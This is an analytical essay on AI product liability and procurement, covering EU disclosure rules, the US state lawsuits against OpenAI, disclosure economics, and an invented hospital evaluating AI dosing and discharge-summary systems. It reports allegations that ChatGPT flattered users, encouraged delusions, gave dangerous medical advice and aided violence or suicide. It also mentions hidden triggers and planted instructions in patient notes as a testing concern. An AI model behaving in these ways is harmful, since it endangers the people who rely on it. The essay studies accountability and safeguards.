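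The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. Many summaries, including Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, use the wording from before a May 2026 correction, "after December 9th".

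The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But the directive changes what happens when the company holds the proof:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can require the company to present the material in a form that people can understand.
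3. If the evidence includes trade secrets, the court can take measures to keep them confidential during and after the case.
4. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
5. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.
6. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

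The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help an injured person in court.

Sometimes a claimant can't explain the failure even after the company discloses everything. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it.

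The disclosure rule gives developers an incentive not to test, because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that never tested its model on kidney patients has nothing to hand over, so step 4 doesn't apply. A company that tests carefully creates evidence that a claimant can use against it. The rules on complexity and on safety breaches reduce this incentive but don't remove it.

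Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. A bank that loses money because of a coding tool has to rely on its contract or on other law. But no contract term can limit a company's liability to an injured person.

#### What depends on national law

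Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A claimant normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may have a case against the state.

Countries can't make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. The most important exception for AI concerns the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence normally frees a company from liability, but a country can keep an existing rule that removes it, or introduce one for specific products if the public interest justifies it. Where the defence still applies, developers will probably use it for failures that no known test would have found. National law also decides whether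 a victim can be compensated for pain and suffering. Anyone assessing a claim therefore needs the national statute as well as the directive.

### American discovery and the suits against OpenAI

American courts rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath. Judges can restrict sensitive material to lawyers and experts. If a company destroys evidence it should have kept, a judge may penalise the company, in serious cases by telling the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to it.

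A plaintiff has to file the complaint before discovery begins. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, therefore alleges its facts "based on information and belief", the usual phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove from first-hand knowledge. The claims in such a complaint still need to be checked.

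State attorneys general have an advantage over private plaintiffs because they can demand documents before they sue. In June 2026, a coalition of them subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user retention, health data, minors, company policies and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree), according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Forty-two states took part (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*).

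Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings" in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't and collected children's data without proper consent, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The harms the states list include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and helping with violence and suicide or failing to discourage them.

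Because these are largely consumer protection cases, much depends on what OpenAI knew when it made its safety claims. Internal tests, user complaints and staff messages could show this, and OpenAI holds nearly all of them. The problem of many hands is smaller here because OpenAI both developed ChatGPT and offers it to the public.

The eight October suits aren't eight independent pieces of evidence, because the states coordinated them and share the same counsel. Bernard and Hendrix also found large identical passages in the suits. The states' claims remain allegations.

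OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Both figures may be right, but an average shows little about the teenagers most at risk. If 1% of teenage users spent five hours a day talking to ChatGPT, they would add only three minutes to the average. OpenAI has the full distribution of usage times, and the states can ask for it in discovery.

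The public may never see the evidence the states obtain, because courts often seal confidential documents and many cases settle before trial. Outsiders can look for unsealed exhibits and for any settlement terms that require publication.

#### What the SAFE AI Act would change

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials might learn of a risk before it hurt anyone.

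A victim would then have a clear defendant, even if several companies had helped to build the product. This would help less with missing evidence if the victim still had to prove carelessness, because the developer's records would matter as much as they do now. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, and the draft wouldn't override stronger state laws.

### Should the party with the secrets carry the burden of proof?

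One argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it can search its own test results in an afternoon, while a patient might need years of litigation to see them. A rule that favours whoever reveals least also rewards secrecy. Some of the states suing OpenAI already want a version of this for future models, and are asking courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models' alignment with human values can be demonstrated, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

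A company's silence can also be evidence in itself, but its strength depends on why companies stay silent. Suppose that a share *p* of systems in such disputes is defective, that companies with defective systems never release their records, and that a share *s* of companies with sound systems also refuse, to protect their secrets. The probability that a silent company's system is defective is

p / (p + (1 − p)s)

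If *p* is 20%, the results are:

| Companies with sound systems that stay silent | Chance that a silent company's system is defective |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |

A company's refusal to disclose evidence is strong evidence of a defect if companies can disclose safely, but it barely raises the suspicion above the original 20% if nearly all of them refuse. Confidentiality in court helps claimants as well as companies because it removes the innocent reason for refusing. Presuming a defect is much fairer when a company refuses despite a judge's offer of confidentiality than when it has only declined to answer a customer's email.

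One argument against making the developer carry the whole burden is that the deployer can also reduce the risk. A hospital knows when it can't check a system that gives medical advice, and it could use the system only for appointments or have a pharmacist approve every dose. Not knowing about the developer's tests doesn't excuse the hospital from taking such precautions. A developer also can't easily disprove a claim about a product that somebody else configured, and a rival could use a weak lawsuit to search for the developer's secrets.

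Deployers can fairly blame some of this on their weak bargaining position. Cobbe and colleagues note that suppliers often offer standard take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and that customers may be small companies without AI expertise. A village clinic can't negotiate with Google as a national health service can. That explains why the clinic lacks the test results, but not why it used the system for a task where an error could kill someone.

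*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This suggests that each party should also bear the burden of proof for the facts it controls. The developer should have to account for its tests and training, the host for the version it ran, and the deployer for its instructions and its decision to rely on the system. A developer's secrecy should count against it when deciding what the model was like, but shouldn't clear a deployer that knowingly took a serious risk.

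None of this should delay the patient's compensation. People have already argued for strict liability for algorithmic systems because responsibility is hard to assign when many parties contribute, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. A court can order one company to pay, and the companies can argue afterwards about who reimburses whom.

### A wrong dose, traced through three companies

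An invented case shows how these rules work together. In February 2027 a private hospital in the EU launches a chatbot under its own name. The chatbot runs on a developer's closed model, which a cloud company hosts. In April a man with kidney disease asks how much of his blood thinner to take. The chatbot's answer is twice the correct dose. He takes it and spends three weeks in hospital with internal bleeding.

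The disclosed records eventually show the following:

| Company | What it did | What it knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Published an overall medical score but left out the results for kidney patients | The model got their doses wrong in about 1% of its January tests |
| Host | Switched to a 4-bit version of the model in March, without telling anyone | Compression can reduce accuracy |
| Hospital | Removed an instruction to send dose questions to a pharmacist, because patients complained of delays | It had no results for kidney patients |

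A court's expert runs the man's question 2,000 times on the original model and 2,000 times on the 4-bit version, with the hospital's instructions as they were in April. The original gives a wrong dose 20 times (1%) and the 4-bit version 140 times (7%). If compression only added errors and never prevented any, the chance that the original would have answered this patient correctly is

(7 − 1) / 7 = 86%

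The expert then restores the hospital's old instruction, and the chatbot refers all 2,000 questions to the pharmacist. So the host's change very probably caused the wrong answer, and the hospital's change almost certainly let it reach the patient. These chances don't have to add up to 100%, because the harm needed both changes.

The developer's known fault probably didn't produce this answer, but if the developer had published the 1% figure, the hospital might have kept the pharmacist. The host and the hospital seem to deserve most of the blame, the host for secretly making a change it could easily have announced, and the hospital for removing a cheap safeguard from a dangerous task. The developer deserves a smaller share for leaving out a result any hospital would have wanted.

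The patient doesn't need to settle any of this first. Under the directive, the hospital may count as the manufacturer because it put its name on the chatbot, and the developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. The host's liability is less certain and depends partly on whether its service counts as a component or its change counts as a substantial modification. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can try to recover some of it from the others.

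The defendants could argue that a wrong dose is just bad information. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that wrong health advice in a printed newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The patient could answer that the software malfunctioned at the task the hospital offered it for. The patient's argument seems stronger, because the chatbot calculated an answer for one person instead of printing an author's text, but courts haven't settled the point.

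The expert could run the test only because the host had kept the 4-bit version. Without that version, the 7% would have been unknown, and the patient would have had to argue that proof was excessively difficult.

### Contract terms that would have helped

The hospital could have prevented most of this uncertainty before signing. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, written for organisations that buy AI and other automated systems, treats purchasing as a "critical gatekeeper" and tells buyers to put guardrails in the contract. Yoo says technical standards can clarify which company in the chain handles which function. A contract can also clarify this for a single purchase.

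| Term | What to ask for | What it would have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit rights | Test results relevant to the buyer's use, and permission for the buyer or its expert to run further tests | The hospital would have seen the 1% failure rate before launch |
| Notice of model changes | Thirty days' written notice of any change to the model, its precision, its filters or its fallback, and the right to stay on the old version meanwhile | The hospital could have tested the 4-bit version before patients used it |
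| Logs | The time, model version, settings, instructions, question and answer for every exchange, with a copy for the buyer | Everyone would have known which version answered the patient |
| Preservation | A duty to keep the exact version and all related records after a reported incident | The expert's test wouldn't have depended on luck |
| Indemnity | Reimbursement for claims that result from the supplier's undisclosed faults or unannounced changes | The host would have had to repay at least part of the hospital's costs |

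Both the developer and the host need to accept these terms. The developer's promise not to change the model is of little use if the host can compress it, and a contract with the host doesn't give the hospital access to the developer's tests. If the hospital deals with only one of them, that company should have to obtain the same promises from the other.

The AI Act's six-month minimum is too short for logs that may become evidence. Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim can generally arise up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear. But keeping every patient's conversation for ten years would create a serious privacy risk. A reasonable compromise is to keep version and settings records for the full period,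 delete ordinary conversations much sooner, and preserve everything connected with a complaint.

An indemnity is worth only as much as the supplier can pay, and many contracts cap it at a year's fees. If the hospital pays €40,000 a year and owes the patient €600,000, such a cap would leave the hospital to pay €560,000 itself. The hospital should ask for a higher cap on injury claims and for proof of insurance. If it builds the chatbot itself and buys software from a very small supplier, it should also check that the contract doesn't waive its right to recover the money from that supplier, since the directive allows such a waiver in that case.

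A small buyer may get none of these terms, but it can still keep its own logs, rerun a fixed set of dose questions every week, and leave the instruction about the pharmacist in place.

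## Weighing the gaps and deciding whether to rely on the system

When a buyer has to sign, some of its questions will still be unanswered. The supplier may have given no error rate for kidney patients, or called its data sources proprietary. The buyer then has to decide how bad a sign each gap is and whether it matters for the intended use. Economists have studied the meaning of such silences since the early 1980s.

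### Why silence ought to mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes each hold zero to 100 apples. The seller can write "at least six apples" on a box or leave it blank, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. A buyer who reads "at least six" should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same logic, a blank box is probably empty. Grossman assumed a single seller whose customers never come back, which favours concealment, and found that the seller still does best by disclosing everything.

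The argument, known as the unravelling argument, also works with many companies. Suppose their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay for the quality they expect. If every company is silent, buyers expect 50, so every company above 50 gains by disclosing its quality. The remaining silent companies average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, then those above 12.5, until only the worst has no reason to disclose. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not falsify it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism" about anything missing.

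AI companies don't behave this way, as their low average score in the 2025 transparency index shows. Milgrom's result requires free communication and a buyer who can tell that something is missing, and often neither condition holds. A hospital can't be suspicious about an unpublished test it has never heard of. This is a good reason to send every supplier the same list of questions.

### When speaking is expensive

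Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simple version. A company of quality x that speaks receives x − c, where c is the cost of disclosure. A company that stays silent receives the average quality of all the silent companies. At the threshold T, a company does equally well either way:

T − c = average quality of companies below T

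If quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, that average is T/2, so T = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Who stays silent | Average quality of silent companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 5 | Companies below 10 | 5 |
| 20 | Companies below 40 | 20 |
| 40 | Companies below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

At c = 20, a company of quality 40 would receive 40 − 20 = 20 by speaking, the same as it gets by staying silent. At c = 50, even a perfect company gains nothing by speaking, so no company does. Buyers then learn nothing from a company's silence and still expect its quality to be 50.

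The cost of disclosure, c, is high for a real trade secret. A developer that publishes its method of cleaning medical data gives that method to its rivals, so good and bad developers both keep quiet. Adding the number of questions to a published test score takes almost no effort, so c is low. If c is 2, the silent companies average 2, and a buyer should be very suspicious of them.

A buyer can also lower the supplier's cost of disclosure. Suppose publishing a document would cost a supplier 40, but showing it to one expert under a confidentiality agreement would cost 5. If the supplier refuses that offer too, the average quality the buyer should expect falls from 40 to 5. Asking for precise figures also helps. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes Verrecchia's later result that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it then harms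 them more.

### When the company may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that rivals couldn't use. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether the managers have it. A company that withholds a bad result can then look the same as one that never ran the test.

Let p be the probability that a company has no result and can't prove it, and let disclosure be free. Using the formula in Smith's notes with the same 0 to 100 scale, the threshold and the average quality of silent companies are both

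T = 100√p / (1 + √p)

| Chance that the company has no result | Average quality of silent companies | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |

The model treats companies without a result as average, which is generous to an AI developer because one that never tested its system on kidney patients has never had the chance to fix what the test would have found. A buyer can remove much of the doubt by asking the supplier, "Have you run this test?" and putting the answer in the contract, since a supplier who is comfortable leaving something out may be much less comfortable signing a false statement.

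### Reading a particular silence

A buyer should check a few other explanations before assuming the worst. A company may withhold a result because it doesn't know which answer its audience wants. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) examines this problem. For example, some hospitals would see a high refusal rate as caution and others as a nuisance.

Even the strongest companies may stay silent. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous ability in its own AI model. A public warning helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. Suppose a warning is worth 40 to the laboratory, the effort of preparing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 on the same scale, and the rival always speeds up in response. If the rival's response sets an ordinary laboratory back by 10 and an advanced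 one by 30, the ordinary one warns 30% of the time and the advanced one 10%. Ding's model shows only that this can happen, though OpenAI has said it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The argument has little bearing on a hospital's questions, because an error rate in patient summaries would hardly reveal a breakthrough.

Carelessness is another innocent explanation, and the pattern of gaps can help to test it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, notes that inattention should produce uneven gaps, but not gaps that are all in the same direction. A supplier that leaves out some flattering facts along with the unflattering ones may be disorganised, but carelessness is a poor explanation if every missing figure is one that would probably look bad.

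Most people err in the supplier's favour. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many recipients weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. A hospital that buys an AI system once every few years gets very little feedback.

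Grossman also suggested that a warranty against failures both sides can observe can substitute for information a seller can't prove. A supplier could agree to refund its fees if serious errors exceed an agreed rate. Refusing would be a bad sign, but a weaker one than in Grossman's model, where failure depends only on the seller's quality, whereas a hospital's own messy records can also cause errors.

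### A hospital chooses a summariser

A hypothetical hospital wants AI to draft the summary it sends to a patient's next doctor after a hospital stay. It is choosing between a closed model hosted by a cloud company and an open-weight model it would run itself. It first lists the claims that matter.

| Claim | Who can verify it | Best evidence | What stays unknown | Cost of being wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
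| Summaries include what the next doctor needs | The hospital | A local test against full records | Rare omissions, unusual patients | Very high, since a missing allergy can kill |
| Summaries contain nothing false | The hospital | The same test | Rare inventions | High, though a doctor who knows the patient may notice |
| The model in use is the one the hospital tested | Closed: developer and host. Open: the hospital | Closed: a pinned version, a notice clause and repeated checks. Open: the fingerprint of the saved file | Closed: small changes. Open: very little | High, since the test would no longer apply |
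| Nobody else keeps the notes or trains on them | Closed: developer and host. Open: the hospital's IT staff | Closed: the contract and an outside security audit. Open: network logs | Closed: what the companies' staff can read. Open: holes in the hospital's own security | Very high and permanent |
| No hidden trigger or planted instruction alters a summary | Nobody completely | Attack tests, including notes with planted instructions | Triggers that nobody tried | Moderate while the model can only write drafts |
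| Someone will repair faults | Closed: the developer. Open: the hospital or a contractor | Past repairs and a support contract | Whether the support will last | Moderate, since doctors can write summaries themselves |

The open-weight model gives the hospital more control over the version and the data, but only if its staff can run and secure the system. Neither option comes with good evidence about omissions, so the hospital has to collect its own.

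#### The local test

Omissions deserve particular attention. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements in 147 AI summaries of patient records. It also cites a study of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, in which 47% had omissions and 42% had inventions, so the balance between the two depends on the system and the task.

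The hospital might hope to use a second AI model to check the summaries. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one of them flawed, and measured how often they rated the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 0.5. The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Results improved when the AI listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions. Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company that may gain if ordinary checks look weak, but the team released its benchmark and every judgement, so others can check the result.

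Clinicians therefore have to do the acceptance test, and they can borrow the method of listing facts first:

1. Choose 300 routine discharges at random from the past three months, plus 100 complex ones, from patients with kidney disease or more than ten medicines.
2. Have two clinicians read each record and list the facts a summary must contain, before they see any summary.
3. Run both models on every record with the instructions and settings the hospital will use. Mix their drafts with the summaries that doctors originally wrote, and hide which is which.
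4. Check every listed fact in every summary, then look for statements the record doesn't support.
5. Ask a third clinician to settle disagreements about serious errors.

The doctors' summaries are there for comparison and shouldn't be treated as the standard for accuracy. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

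Suppose the test finds these numbers of summaries with a serious error, meaning a missing or wrong allergy, medicine or pending test result:

| Who wrote the summary | 300 routine discharges | 100 complex discharges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 15 (5%) | 8 (8%) |
| Closed model | 9 (3%) | 11 (11%) |
| Open-weight model | 18 (6%) | 16 (16%) |

On routine discharges, the closed model's true error rate is plausibly between 1.6% and 5.6%, and the open-weight model's between 3.8% and 9.3%. If both models failed on four of the same patients, the closed model alone failed on five others and the open-weight model alone failed on 14 others. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The closed model is probably better, but this test isn't enough to be sure.

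#### The decision rule

The hospital will reject the system, however much it saves, if an error rate at the bad end of the plausible range would expose patients to serious errors more often than they face them now. For each claim it can't test, the hospital also multiplies the chance that the claim is false by the loss that would follow, and compares the result with the benefit.

Doctors make serious errors in 5% of the hospital's 15,000 routine summaries a year, or 750. At the high end of its estimated error range, the closed model would make them in 840, and doctors checking its drafts would need to catch about one in nine of those errors to keep patients as safe as they are now. The open-weight model's high end is 1,395, and doctors would need to catch nearly half. The hospital can measure how many errors doctors catch by giving them drafts with known omissions in a training session. The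 closed model made more errors than doctors did on complex discharges, so the hospital does not use AI drafts for those patients.

The other part of the rule concerns privacy. If each draft saves ten minutes, doctors gain 2,500 hours a year, worth €200,000 at €80 an hour. The closed service costs €60,000, which leaves a net saving of €140,000. The hospital estimates that a leak of patients' notes through the supplier would cost €10 million, so the expected loss outweighs the saving if the yearly chance of a leak is above 1.4%. The hospital can't know that chance precisely, but it only has to judge whether it is above or below 1.4%.

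The supplier has left two questions unanswered. It won't describe how it chose its medical training data. The hospital accepts this gap because the method is plausibly a trade secret and the local test measures the effect of those choices anyway. The supplier also hasn't stated how long it keeps customers' text or which staff can read it. This silence is a much worse sign, because a rival would gain almost nothing from the answer. If the supplier gave a clear answer and the retention period was short, the hospital would put the yearly chance of a leak at 0.5%. Without a clear answer, it would put the chance at 2% and reject the system.

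| Outcome | When it fits | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rely | The system meets the safety standard without a doctor's check, and no open question could reverse the decision | A rise in errors, an unannounced model change or a serious incident |
| Rely within limits | The system meets the standard only for some patients, or only with a doctor's check | A good result in a larger test on complex patients would widen the limits. Doctors missing more errors than expected would narrow them |
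| Demand more | One answer could reverse the decision, and the supplier could give it cheaply | The answer, or a deadline that passes without one |
| Refuse | The system fails even within limits, or an uncheckable claim could cause a large permanent loss | A new version that passes the same test, or hosting that the hospital controls |

The hospital demands an answer within 30 days to its question about storage. If the answer is good, it will rely on the closed model for routine discharges only, with a doctor signing every summary. If not, it will reject the closed model and try to make the open-weight one safe enough.

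An automatic check for omissions could help with that. Lin and colleagues trained a program on clinicians' past summaries to predict which sentences in a record matter, then had an AI model check whether the new summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten of its warnings for each of 25 patients, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. The check costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, or at most $1,950 a year for this hospital. Doctors' time would cost more, since they would also have to dismiss roughly four unconfirmed warnings per summary. The reviewed warnings came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a hospital that chose open weights to keep its notes in-house would have to run the check on a local model and test it again.

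#### The monitoring plan

After launch, clinicians check 50 random draft summaries a week against the full records, using the same method as in the test, and add up the results every four weeks. At the 3% error rate from the test, they should find about six serious errors in 200 drafts. The hospital investigates if they find 12 or more, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time, or roughly once every four years. If the true rate doubled to 6%, the count would reach 12 within four weeks 54% of the time and within eight weeks 79% of the time. Clinicians have to check the drafts as the model wrote them, because a doctor's corrections could hide a decline.

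That is too slow for a sudden fault, so the hospital also does the following:

- It runs a fixed set of invented patient records through the system every day and compares the answers with saved ones.
- It gives family doctors and patients an easy way to report a missing fact, and a clinician reads every report within one working day.
- It stops using drafts for the affected group of patients after any error that causes serious harm, until someone has found the cause.
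- It repeats a smaller version of the original test after any change to the model, the instructions or the hospital's record system.

Changes to the record system can lower performance even if the model stays the same. This can happen when incoming data no longer resembles the data used to train and test the system, which ForHumanity calls data drift. A new template that moves allergies to a different page could be enough to cause it.

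### Large suppliers and untested open models

Strict demands for evidence can favour large companies. An outside evaluation that costs €50,000 works out at €100 per hospital for a supplier with 500 hospitals and €10,000 per hospital for one with five. A small supplier with an excellent product might lose to a supplier with a mediocre product and a large compliance department.

A buyer might avoid some of this by applying Verrecchia's model. Disclosure costs a small supplier more relative to its sales, so the buyer should infer less from its lack of an expensive audit. But a small company can state its error rate, its base model and how long it stores data almost as cheaply as a large one, so the buyer should make no allowance for its size if it withholds those. Two smaller developers, Writer and AI21 Labs, disclosed far more than Google or OpenAI in the 2025 transparency index.

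Buyers can also take on some of the cost. The invented hospital paid for its own test and gave every candidate the same records. Several hospitals could share the work, as long as each still ran a small sample of its own. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that many organisations lack the resources to design their own assurance process, and offer a ready-made one with interview questions, a rating scale and a report template. They have tried it only on a system that tags business documents and another that helps allocate housing, so a hospital would have to adapt it. For a low-risk use, such as drafting meeting invitations, most of these demands are unnecessary, whatever the supplier's size.

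The opposite worry is that a rule rewarding openness will favour open-weight models that anyone can inspect but few people have tested for the job. The government tests of GLM-5.2 covered cyberattacks, science and mathematics, so a hospital can't infer from them how often the model would leave out an allergy. A closed model may have had months of testing inside the company, but outsiders can give that testing only partial credit if they can't see the results.

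The rule should therefore give credit for completed tests and treat the ability to test as an opportunity that costs money to use. In the invented hospital example, the open-weight model's version and privacy were easier to verify, but it made twice as many serious errors on routine discharges. If the hospital had scored the two models on openness alone, it would have chosen the one that was probably worse for its patients.
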